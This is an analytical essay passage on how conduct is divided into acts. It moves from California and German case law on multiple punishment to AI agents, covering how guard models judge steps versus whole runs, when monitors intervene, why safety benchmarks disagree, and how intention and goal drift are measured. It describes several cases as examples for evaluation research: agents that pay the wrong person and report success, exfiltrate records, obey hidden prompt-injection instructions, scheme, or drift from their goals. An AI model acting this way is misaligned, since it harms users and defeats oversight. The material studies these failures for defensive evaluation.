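An objective can unite almost any set of crimes if we describe it broadly enough. In *People v. Perez* (1979), the defendant had sexually assaulted a woman in several different ways over 45 minutes to an hour. He argued that he had only one objective, sexual gratification, and the trial judge agreed. The California Supreme Court rejected this description as "much too broad and amorphous". By the defendant's reasoning, a man who commits a string of separate thefts could say that his one objective was to be rich, and criminals with broader objectives would receive less punishment for the same crimes.

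Justice Stanley Mosk argued in dissent that a robber who takes a wallet from one of the victim's pockets, money from another and a watch from the victim's wrist has committed one punishable crime, not three. He is right about the robber, but the comparison doesn't help Perez, because the robber takes several things under one threat, whereas Perez attacked his victim repeatedly.

The majority asked whether any of the assaults was a means of committing another, made another easier or was incidental to another. This was a better method than choosing a name for what Perez wanted. None of the assaults met any of these conditions, so the court could punish each one. Anscombe's questions to the man at the pump would give the same result, since nobody could explain one of Perez's assaults by saying that it was how he committed the next. But the method doesn't answer Schauer's objection. Latimer's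 kidnapping did make the rapes easier, and the objective test still treated them as one.

A court can also describe an objective too narrowly. Justice Goodwin Liu, concurring in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Jones* (2012), discussed a sex offender who broke two duties to report by moving from one county to another without telling the authorities in either. An earlier court had declined to find a separate objective for each county, because his only aim was to avoid police surveillance and he had to break both duties to achieve it. Liu conceded that there is no algorithm for finding the right level of description. A judge who counts objectives must therefore already have some idea of which wrongs belong together.

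### Thirteen blocks

In December 1966, David Hayes drove about thirteen blocks while drunk and knowing that his licence was suspended. He argued in *In re Hayes* (1969) that he had performed one act, driving, but the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that he had performed two.

Mosk, writing for the majority, argued that section 654 concerns only criminal acts, and driving isn't a crime. Hayes's criminal acts, on this view, were driving while drunk and driving with a suspended licence, which were different acts even though they happened at the same time. Mosk imagined someone who goes for a walk drunk, naked and carrying a loaded gun. He thought that person would commit three criminal acts, although the walking itself is a single innocent act.

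Mosk also discussed a drunk driver who sets out at 11.50 p.m. with a licence that expires at midnight. Hayes's argument seemed to imply that this driver could receive two punishments, one for driving drunk before midnight and one for driving without a valid licence after it. Mosk thought it arbitrary to punish him more than a drunk driver whose licence had been invalid from the start.

The driver makes a useful comparison with the church walker. His car never stops, but the legal status of its movement changes at midnight, halfway through the journey. His will need not change then, so Aquinas would have no reason to divide the drive, and any division would come from the licensing law.

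Traynor, by now Chief Justice, dissented. He pointed out that driving was the only active element in either crime. Hayes would have deserved two punishments if being drunk and knowing that his licence was suspended had each been a crime in itself, since neither crime would have involved driving. Traynor accepted that possessing two illegal drugs is two acts, because possession is always of a particular thing and a person can possess one drug without the other. He also found a "strange inversion" in the majority's rule, which would punish a person once for two crimes that shared a criminal act but twice for two crimes that shared an innocent one.

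That objection is hard to answer, and in 2012 the California Supreme Court sided with Traynor. Police had found a loaded revolver in the door panel of a car driven by Jarvonne Jones, who had a previous felony conviction. A jury convicted him of possessing a gun as a felon, carrying a concealed gun and carrying a loaded one. The court overruled Hayes and held that possessing or carrying one gun on one occasion may be punished only once. The majority accepted that it might be reasonable to punish Jones more than someone who had broken only one of these laws, but said that the legislature would have to change section 654 first.

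Jones had told the police that he bought the gun for protection. Liu would have decided the case on the basis that this was Jones's only objective. The majority asked what would happen if Jones had also wanted to frighten a rival gang or go hunting. Under the objective test, he might then be punished twice for carrying one gun. The majority preferred a rule under which the number of purposes made no difference.

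Liu agreed with the result but thought that counting physical acts led to "insoluble metaphysical difficulties". Jones had bought the gun three days earlier and kept it at his grandmother's house, so someone could reasonably count keeping it there and carrying it in the car as two acts, or even loading it as a third. The majority avoided this problem by noting that the prosecutor had charged him only with having the gun on the day of his arrest. Liu worried that the number of acts might then depend on how a prosecutor drafted the charges.

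### Which act completed the crime?

Four years later the same court gave its clearest account of what one physical act is. Walter Schmidt, a rare-coin dealer, was sitting in his van with about $70,000 worth of stock when a man pointed a gun at him and ordered him out. Schmidt twice tried to get the gun. The man drove off, dragging Schmidt about eighteen feet. Tory Corpening, who according to an accomplice had planned the crime, pleaded guilty to carjacking and robbery, among other offences. He received five years for taking the van and another year for taking the coins.

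The appeal court had upheld the extra year on the ground that there were several physical acts, including forcing Schmidt out, struggling with him and driving away. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Corpening* (2016) rejected this way of counting because anyone can divide any act. Driving a car involves getting in, turning a key and pressing a pedal. The judges set out two steps instead:

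1. Ask whether the same physical act completed the outward conduct required for each crime. If it did, the court may punish the defendant only once for it.
2. If there were several acts, ask whether they served one objective. Separate punishments are possible only if there was more than one.

None of the smaller movements was enough by itself to complete either the robbery or the carjacking. Forcibly taking the van with the coins inside completed both, so there was one act and the court did not go on to the second step.

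It doesn't matter that an act has parts, because the judge starts with the definition of each crime and looks for the conduct that satisfies it. But the test works only where someone has already defined the wrongs. We can use it to show that the Dutchman's lie was complete when he spoke, because lying has a fairly clear definition, but not to count the acts of vanity a man commits over a mile.

The order of the steps also means that courts can use a shared purpose to join several physical acts, but can't use different purposes to divide a single one. A defendant with two objectives for one criminal act still gets one punishment. For Aquinas, by contrast, a change of will can divide a single physical movement. If vain walking and devout walking were both crimes in California, the church walker could argue that he took only one walk. The prosecutor would reply that the first half of the walk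 completed one crime and the second half the other. The prosecutor would have a good case under the court's test, but only because the law had made the walker's purpose part of each crime.

### Recent changes in California

The legislature has since changed how judges punish conduct found to be one act. Judges used to have to apply the law with the longest possible sentence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 518* (2021) has let them use either law since 2022, and under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 4.424* (2025) the judge chooses which punishment to impose and which to suspend. In *People v. Jacobo* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that a trial court had wrongly failed to make this choice. Jacobo's lawyer had argued that he meant only to injure, so the sentence for an injury offence should take priority over the one for attempted murder. The choice between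 two true legal descriptions of one act can therefore matter as much as the number of acts.

Courts also consider whether the conduct was interrupted. The Sixth District Appellate Program, which supports lawyers for defendants on appeal, describes a man convicted of five armed robberies and four counts of possessing a gun as a felon. California's Attorney General conceded that nothing showed a break in his possession of the gun, so there should be only one possession conviction. The robberies remained separate. His continuous possession resembles that of McHugh and Callan's burglar, who commits one long sin while keeping his tools for years.

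A December 2025 ruling shows how much the number of acts a court counts depends on why it is counting. Troy Lee Shaw killed a mother and her young child while driving drunk in 2002. After a drink-driving conviction in 2020, he received 25 years to life under California's Three Strikes law, under which people with two serious earlier convictions can face a life sentence for a third. According to the Daily Journal's *Two deaths from one act don't equal two strikes, high court rules* (2025), the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision upholding that sentence, because one criminal act should not count as two strikes.

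Traynor's holding that one act of violence against two people can deserve two punishments is consistent with the strikes ruling, because a sentence measures how culpable someone was for a crime, whereas the strikes rule concerns how to treat a repeat offender. A post by the law firm Horvitz & Levy quotes the court's explanation that Three Strikes sentencing does not exist to punish old crimes again. Criminal Legal News' *California Supreme Court Announces Single Criminal Act Harming Multiple Victims* adds that several acts in one course of conduct can still count as separate strikes, even if section 654 allowed only one punishment for them at the time, so the count can differ between sentencing and the strikes law.

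### Natural unity of action in German law

German courts also punish one act more lightly than several. Under section 52 of the German Criminal Code, someone whose single act breaks several laws, or breaks one law several times, receives one penalty. Under section 53, someone who commits several offences by separate acts generally receives an aggregate sentence, which is heavier than the harshest individual sentence but lighter than the sum of them all.

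Judges can treat several movements as one act under the doctrine of *natural unity of action* (*natürliche Handlungseinheit*). The movements must come from a single will and be close together in time and place. An ordinary observer must also be able to see them as one piece of conduct, which is what "natural" refers to here. For example, a man who punches another six times in a brawl has committed one act. The doctrine differs from Aquinas's natural unity, which a movement has regardless of what anyone wills.

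The onlooker's view limits what can count as one act in a way that Neal's objective test does not. A swindler may have one plan for a whole year, but nobody watching would see a year of frauds as one piece of conduct. German courts once had a separate doctrine that let them treat such a series as one continuing offence, but the Federal Court of Justice largely abandoned it in 1994. Schauer would presumably have welcomed that change.

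Under the German rules, Neal's throwing the gasoline and setting it alight would probably count as one act despite the two victims. He would receive one penalty, and the court could consider the second victim when deciding how severe to make it. California also accounts for the second victim, but by adding a second sentence. German judges are more reluctant to treat separate attacks on different people as one act, though they may do so when a gunman fires several shots within seconds.

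### Do courts need a theory of action?

In *Act and Crime* (1993), Michael Moore proposes a coarse-grained theory for the law, in which an act is a bodily movement caused by the agent's volition. The theory fits the decision to overrule *Hayes*, because "driving while drunk" and "driving while suspended" describe the same driving.

The theory is less helpful for deciding how much conduct counts as one act. Hayes must have turned the wheel and pressed the pedals many times in thirteen blocks. Moore can say that each of those movements was both drunken and unlicensed, but he needs something else to explain why together they make up one drive. In Corpening, the definition of the crime determined which movements made up one act.

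On Goldman's fine-grained view, driving while drunk and driving while suspended are different acts because they involve different properties. The majority in Hayes held a view close to this. If judges read "act" in section 654 this way, the section would protect hardly anyone, since different laws nearly always forbid acts with different properties. Goldman could reply, as he does about John's kiss, that the court should count drivings, and that Hayes's two offences involved only one driving.

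In *Neal*, Traynor joined the arson to the two attempted murders but kept the attempted murders apart, because he thought that was what Neal deserved. Neither Moore's theory nor Goldman's gives this result. Moore's gives no reason to divide the attempted murders, because throwing and lighting the gasoline threatened both victims at once. Goldman's divides them, because trying to kill Mr Raymond and trying to kill Mrs Raymond are different properties, but it also separates the arson from them.

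In Fagan's case, Moore's view that an omission is the absence of an act favours Bridge's answer that Fagan did nothing. Switching off the ignition was a bodily movement, but it wasn't what kept the wheel on the foot. Hornsby, another critic of Moore, distinguishes the events that are a person's actions from the things a person does, and allows that people can do something intentionally without moving, as when someone lets a telephone ring. In that sense Fagan did something while he sat in the car, because he intentionally left the wheel on the man's foot. Bridge could have accepted this and still allowed the appeal, because he did not think that leaving a wheel on a man's foot was an assault.

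## At what level is the conduct of an AI agent judged?

The judges in Fagan's case had to decide where his act ended. An AI agent's conduct is already divided, because the software that runs it logs each thing the agent does as a separate entry. Engineers chose those divisions to make the software work, and the divisions may not suit someone judging what the agent did.

An *AI agent*, in the sense used here, is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment app. It works in a loop:

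1. The model reads its *context*, the text that holds the user's request and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It produces more text, which may include a *tool call*, a command for another program.
3. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and continues, until it produces a reply to the user instead of a tool call.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

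*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a much shorter run. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent searches the user's contacts and finds three people with that name: a co-worker, a college classmate and a gym trainer. It pays the co-worker without asking which one the user meant, then reports that the payment went through.

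The smallest unit an evaluator could judge is a single tool call, such as the payment. A *step* is an action together with what the agent observes in return, so the payment and its confirmation make one step. A *prefix* is the part of a run up to some point, such as the moment before the payment. A *turn* covers everything from a user's message to the agent's reply, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of all the steps in one run. Anthropic calls each attempt at a test task a *trial*, and runs several trials because a model's outputs vary. An evaluator could also judge a set of runs, or everything an agent does over months of deployment.

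### One unsafe step is enough

AgentDoG is a *guard model*, which checks an agent's conduct for safety. Its developers define a trajectory as unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. The payment therefore makes the whole trajectory unsafe, although the search was harmless and the final message was accurate. A guard model that checked only the final message would miss the unsafe step.

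This rule resembles Aquinas's rule that one defect makes an act bad, but it is easier to accept because calling a run unsafe doesn't condemn its other steps. The agent also doesn't take the blame for other people's bad intentions. If a user asks for something malicious and the agent refuses, the run counts as safe.

The developers tested guard models on ATBench, a set of 500 artificial runs, half of them unsafe, averaging about nine turns. Four language models first labelled each run. All four agreed on 273 runs, and human experts reviewed the other 227, looking for observable evidence of unsafe conduct rather than mere intent. So even under a simple rule, it was often unclear whether any step was unsafe. The best version of AgentDoG classified 92.8% of the runs correctly, against 90.0% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. A version trained for diagnosis identified how the agent had gone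 wrong in only 32.4% of unsafe runs.

These figures describe guard models, not agents. As *ATBench* (2026) makes clear, the benchmark does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

Evaluators who share the one-step rule can still disagree about which steps are unsafe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions the agent executed, so a forbidden payment that the software blocked would not make a run unsafe. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt at an irreversible operation even if it fails.

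A harder problem for the rule is harm that seems to involve no unsafe step. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases, each pairing a harmful objective with a series of steps that look plausible individually. Suppose an agent looks up where a woman works, when she goes to the gym and which bus she takes home, and then sends a summary to the former partner she is hiding from. Each search is ordinary, and so is sending a summary. If every step is safe, the rule implies that the run is safe.

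A defender of the rule can reply that sending the summary was unsafe, given what was in it and who received it. This is right, but it means judging the last step in light of the earlier ones. The evaluator can no longer judge the whole run by examining each step in isolation and adding up the results.

### Judging consequences step by step

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, present CRATE-S, a method for checking agents that operate mobile phones. It begins with each step in isolation. A model that can interpret images receives the action and the screenshot from before it. The model describes anything on the screen that bears on safety, predicts the action's effect, and classifies that effect as risky or not. It then reads the descriptions of all the steps together and gives a verdict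 on the run.

One practical reason for working this way is that a long series of screenshots can overload a model. Yang and colleagues also built a related method that judges whether agents complete their tasks. When they removed its step-by-step stage and gave one model the raw screenshots, the method's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.1%.

CRATE-S does not receive the user's request, because its developers wanted to assess how the agent operates the phone rather than whether the instruction was safe. With only the screen and the tap as evidence, it cannot detect some errors, such as paying the wrong Zhang Wei.

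Yang and colleagues tested CRATE-S on 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs. With the better of two underlying models, it classified 71.1% of them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe runs it caught, was about 0.70. It did much worse at finding the first unsafe step, scoring 28.8 out of 100. This measure gives full marks for the exact step and deducts a fifth for each step of error. The best earlier method scored 23.5 with the same model. CRATE-S may therefore classify an unsafe run correctly without finding what was wrong with it.

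### When to stop an agent

A guard that runs alongside an agent has to decide when to intervene. Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe run:

- The *signal* is the first action that shows concrete intent or preparation for the later violation.
- The *boundary* is the first action that is itself unsafe.
- The *harm step* is the first action that does the harm, and so the last one at which stopping the agent would prevent it.

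Suppose an agent has permission to read personnel records for an internal report. It reads them, looks up the address of a company that buys personal data, copies the records to an outside folder against company policy, and emails the buyer a link. Looking up the buyer is the signal, copying the records is the boundary, and sending the link is the harm step. Reading the records remains blameless, because under these rules later unsafe conduct does not turn innocent information-gathering into a violation. The man who decided to steal a watch only when he reached his friend's gate could defend his journey across town in the same way.

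StepSafe, the guard model that Gu and colleagues trained on these labels, is meant to let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent from the boundary onwards. In a test on 4,033 runs, the smaller of its two versions failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe runs and left 80.0% of safe runs alone. The larger version failed to intervene in time in fewer unsafe runs (21.7%), but left only 74.8% of safe runs alone.

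In 1,260 unsafe runs where the agent had acted at least once before the harm step, the larger version first intervened exactly at that step in 29.3%. It intervened too late or not at all in 10.9%, and earlier in the rest. Some of the early interventions may have been well-timed questions and others false alarms about something harmless. A score for the whole run would count both as successes.

A language model labelled each run after reading it to the end, and a second model checked the labels. A guard, however, has to judge a run while it is still going on. *JANUS* (2026) allows for this by labelling prefixes of runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and nearly 30% of its 75,180 training examples are labelled potentially unsafe. *DreamGuard* (2026) leaves a run out of its timing measures if the record doesn't reliably show at which step the run became unsafe, but keeps the label for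 the whole run.

### A run of two hundred steps

Suppose that each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of being unsafe, whatever happens at the other steps. The chance that a 200-step run contains no unsafe step is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of such runs contain at least one. A developer could truthfully say that 99% of the agent's steps are safe, and a critic that about 87% of its runs are unsafe.

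Most of the difference comes from the length of the run. With nine steps, about the average number of turns in an ATBench run, under 9% of runs would be unsafe. The chance of an unsafe step would have to fall to about one in 20,000 for only 1% of 200-step runs to be unsafe.

The assumption that steps are independent matters just as much. If all the unsafe steps fell in one run out of every hundred, and every step in that run was unsafe, 1% of steps and 1% of runs would be unsafe. If every run had exactly two unsafe steps, 1% of steps would still be unsafe, but 100% of runs would be. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small early error can cascade into serious actions later.

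The share of unsafe runs also depends on where runs end. If the developer cut each 200-step run into twenty runs of ten steps, that share would drop from 87% to under 10%, even though the agent did the same things. This is the regrouping problem that arose with the two skiers. It matters in practice because people can sometimes choose where a run ends. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (2026), users of OpenAI's coding agent can resume a conversation after a restart, split it into branches or roll it back.

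By the same arithmetic, a guard with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt 87% of safe 200-step runs. Gu and colleagues counted a run as flagged if the guard intervened at any step, which may help explain why AgentDoG, a guard trained to judge completed runs, flagged 58.7% of the safe runs in their tests.

### Why two tests of the same risk can disagree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 safety benchmarks by the level at which they assess conduct. Sixteen test for a specific forbidden *action*. Ten assess the *outcome* of the whole task. Eleven test for a *pattern* of unsafe conduct across many scenarios, and three are meant to measure a *disposition*, meaning what the agent would do given the opportunity.

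In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an agent that reads it. An agent might obey a hidden instruction to transfer money but enter the wrong account number, so that the bank rejects the transfer. An action-level test can record a failure because the agent called the tool the attacker wanted it to call, while an outcome-level test can record a pass because no money moved. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark in which attacks on web agents partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often weren't capable enough to finish what the attacker wanted. More capable agents might do worse on the outcome-level test without being more willing to obey hidden instructions.

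Dispositions are harder to test because nobody can observe them directly. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, the agents' scheming rate fell from 59% to 3% when researchers removed a single tool. A judge who looked only at the runs without that tool would think the agents had almost no tendency to scheme.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them alike. Four of the models show how far the results diverged:

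| Model | AgentHarm (outcome) | AgentDojo (action) | InjecAgent (action) | ODCV-Bench (pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Higher figures are worse. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the study found no evidence that the four benchmarks rank models consistently.

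The level of judgement is one of several possible reasons the benchmark results differ, and this experiment was not designed to separate them. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet targets, so they measure different risks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection at the level of the action, yet every attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in one and none did in the other.

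### Reporting steps and runs together

Someone deciding whether to use an agent on a payroll system needs to know how often a whole run goes wrong. Repairing or stopping the agent requires knowing which step went wrong. The rate of unsafe runs can't be calculated from the rate of unsafe steps, or vice versa, without knowing how long the runs are and how the unsafe steps cluster.

A guard that judges completed runs well may judge single steps badly. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on three benchmarks of completed runs and two of single steps. AgentDoG averaged 74.1% accuracy on runs and 52.5% on steps, while TS-Guard averaged 71.5% on runs and 84.0% on steps. Some of the gap may come from the test cases, which differed between the two levels. Still, a buyer who saw only the figures for runs would choose AgentDoG, even for blocking dangerous actions before they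 happen, which depends on judging single steps.

A score for whole runs can also fail to show whether a guard flagged a run in time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the guard Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% in time to prevent the harm.

*HINTBench* (2026) offers a simple format for reporting safety at the level of both the run and the step. It labels each run safe or unsafe, and for each unsafe run it lists the risky steps and the type of risk at each. If the length of each run were added, a reader could calculate the rate of unsafe runs or of risky steps, and see whether the risky steps were clustered. The format still needs a measure of severity. Li and colleagues point out that many benchmarks treat an unnecessary notification the same as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account.

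### Are these units anything like moral acts?

Suppose one agent deletes a thousand files by running a single script, and another deletes them with a thousand separate tool calls. If each step were a moral act, the second agent would have done a thousand times as many wrong things as the first, even though they did the same damage.

The difference still matters somewhat, because after each call the second model read a result and could have produced something other than another deletion. Grisez counted a kidnapper's choices separately because each was a new chance to stop, and each step gives an agent, or at least its guard, such a chance. This makes the step a sensible unit for deciding when to intervene, but it doesn't show that the model made a new choice each time.

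A search and a payment in an agent's run can belong together because both serve the user's request, just as breaking eggs and heating the pan are both parts of making an omelette. But one run can contain two unrelated requests, and one request can take several runs, so a run's log corresponds only roughly to a request.

The boundary in StepSafe is the closest to a unit people already use to judge conduct. Like the California court in *Corpening*, Gu and colleagues start with a definition of the wrong and look for the action that fits it. This method identifies the violation without determining how many acts led up to it.

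Aquinas's criterion, the agent's will, plays very little part in these methods. CRATE-S has no access to the user's request, and the judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* has no access to the agent's hidden reasoning. StepSafe's signal does refer to intent, but only to intent that an action reveals. None of these methods starts a new unit when an agent's objective changes, whether suddenly or through the gradual change researchers call goal drift. If an agent began by serving its user and ended by following an instruction hidden in an email, its actions would still form a single trajectory.

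## Can changing objectives divide an AI system's run into separate actions?

A shop asks an AI agent to clean its customer database. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects postcodes and deletes accounts that nobody has used for ten years. After sixty steps, the manager tells it to stop cleaning and build a marketing list of customers who might buy garden furniture. The same program keeps running, with the same tools and the same record of earlier steps in its context. It still opens one customer record after another, but now it copies out email addresses.

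The case resembles the walk to church, except that a message from someone else marks the point where the purpose changes.

### Three counts of one run

Aristotle's conditions for one motion fit the run badly. By his rule, a motion that stops and restarts is a new motion. The model computes nothing while it waits for the database to answer, so the agent makes a new motion at every step. If we ignore the pauses, as an operator would, there is one run from the first message to the last. Either way, the manager's second message doesn't change the count.

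If we count by objective, the agent did two things, with the boundary at step sixty. This count depends on the manager's wording. If the message had been "build a marketing list as well", the two objectives would have overlapped, and correcting an email address could have served both. The count also depends on how broadly we describe the objective. Cleaning records and listing likely buyers could both be described as making customer data useful, but the California court in *Perez* had good reason to distrust such broad descriptions.

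Counting by authorisation means asking who permitted what. The manager first let the agent read addresses to correct them, and later let it use them for marketing. Permission and objective often change together, but two variations on the case show that one can change without the other.

| What happens after step sixty | By continuity | By objective | By authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a list and the agent builds it | One | Two | Two, both permitted |
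| Nobody asks for a list, but the agent starts building one | One | Two | Two, the second not permitted |
| The manager withdraws access, but the agent goes on cleaning | One | One | Two, the second not permitted |

The agent in the last row is like the driver whose licence expires at midnight, because its purpose is the same and only the rules have changed.

Someone asking whether the agent wronged the shop would naturally count its actions by authorisation. The objective is a better guide to what the agent will do next. An agent cleaning records will stop when they are clean, while an agent building a list will go on to look for more customers.

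All three counts assume that one agent persists through the change. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to sort AI systems into persistent units with stable, coherent goals. If an agent's identity depended on stable goals, a large enough change of goal might create a new agent rather than a new act. In the database case, the model, its context and its tools all carry over, so it is reasonable to count only one agent.

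### Finding an intention in behaviour

To count by objective, we need some way to tell which objective an agent is pursuing. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

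People often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good. Write π for the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each situation, and π′ for another policy it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

```
expected utility of π  ≤  expected utility of π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it
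```

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also restricts Y to particular circumstances, so that an agent gets no credit for lucky results.)

Suppose that merging duplicate records helps both to clean the database and to build the list. The agent gains 10 points for a clean database and 10 for a list, and loses 5 for the effort, so merging is worth 15 and doing nothing is worth 0. If we guarantee only the clean database or only the list, doing nothing rises to 10, which is still less than 15. If we guarantee both, doing nothing is worth 20, which is more than merging, so the agent intends both.

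The test of imagining one purpose gone would wrongly rule out both purposes here, as it did for the churchgoer with two sufficient reasons. The definition also distinguishes a purpose from a side effect that benefits the agent. If the list were worth only 3 points, merging would be worth 8, and guaranteeing only the clean database would make doing nothing better than merging. The list would then be a side effect.

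We can't read a language model's utility function directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version that tests whether the agent changes what it does when an outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximises its own utility however its surroundings are changed, and that departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it steered the conversation towards fruit. It stopped once the user had said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple".

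In another test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the name "C-4", or the name may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

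With that caution, we can apply the test to the shop's agent. An investigator could copy the run at step forty, add a message saying that a complete garden-furniture list already exists, and let the copy continue. That copy would presumably keep cleaning. A copy from step eighty, given the same message, should stop. If both copies behave this way, the list was an intended outcome at step eighty but not at step forty. An investigator can't test the church walker this way, because nobody can rerun the walk from the halfway point with one fact changed.

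This procedure goes beyond the definition, which covers a single decision. Ward and colleagues leave cases with several decisions to future work. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, but that doesn't help much here, because an agent whose policy is "do whatever the manager last asked" follows the same policy before and after step sixty. To find a change of intention, we have to test the two stretches separately, which means deciding where to test before applying the definition.

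### Measuring intention along a run

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws on a 2023 conference paper, presents a method meant for investigating accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The method starts from a whole sequence of states in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. An intention is a set of states that the agent is trying to reach.

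At each state, Cano Córdoba compares three probabilities of reaching the goal. P_max is the probability under the best policy for reaching it, P_min the probability under the best policy for avoiding it, and P_agent the probability under the agent's own policy. Two measures follow:

```
agency             =  P_max − P_min
intention quotient =  (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
```

Agency measures how much the agent's choices can change the probability of reaching a goal. The intention quotient measures how much of that range the agent uses to make the goal more likely. Suppose that at some step the agent could make the probability of a marketing list as high as 90% or as low as 10%, and that its actual policy makes it 70%. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.75. A car skidding on ice towards a pedestrian may have almost no agency, in which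 case a high quotient is little evidence of intention.

Cano Córdoba scores a whole run by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to states with more agency. This average can hide a change of objective. Suppose agency is constant, and the quotient for the list is 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. The average is 0.5, the same as for an agent whose quotient is 0.5 throughout.

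A further measure, *commitment*, does better because it can begin partway through a run. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some step onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the goal is still possible and not yet almost certain. The shop's agent can therefore count as committed to the list from step sixty. But commitment has to last until the end of the run, so the agent was never committed to cleaning unless the cleaning was nearly finished when the manager interrupted. We could cut the run at step sixty and measure the first part alone, but the measure doesn't determine where to cut.

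Obedient agents also pose a difficulty. Cano Córdoba's basic model uses a policy without memory, which always gives the same action in the same state, though the thesis discusses extending the method to policies with memory. The state includes all the information the agent can use, so it must include the manager's latest message. Suppose the manager is 80% likely to ask for a list, and the agent will build one if and only if asked. Before any request, P_agent is 0.8. The agent could build a list unasked or refuse to build one, so P_max is about 1 and P_min about 0. Its intention quotient for the list is therefore about 0.8 while it is still correcting postcodes. We would ordinarily say that it was ready to build a list, not that it already intended to.

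So neither method is designed for an objective that changes during a run, but either can reveal a change if someone applies it repeatedly to shorter stretches of the run.

### Experiments on goal drift

The manager's message is at least a possible boundary between actions. *Goal drift* is a departure from the original objective that nobody has asked for. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by making language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but it was never directly told to change.

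The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each experiment.

When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted over 30 trading periods. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Also telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply.

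In a second experiment, the instructions themselves called for a change of objective. The model had to pursue profit as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then detect when it had met a target and return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 periods of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, and in the hardest setting it kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

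Models more often failed by leaving things as they were. They bought the right shares after the switch but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Fagan similarly left the wheel on the constable's foot. An evaluator who looked only at each new purchase would find nothing wrong, although the fund still held many oil shares. The shop's agent could fail in the same way if it went back to cleaning after the manager cancelled the list, but left the half-finished list in a folder that everyone could open.

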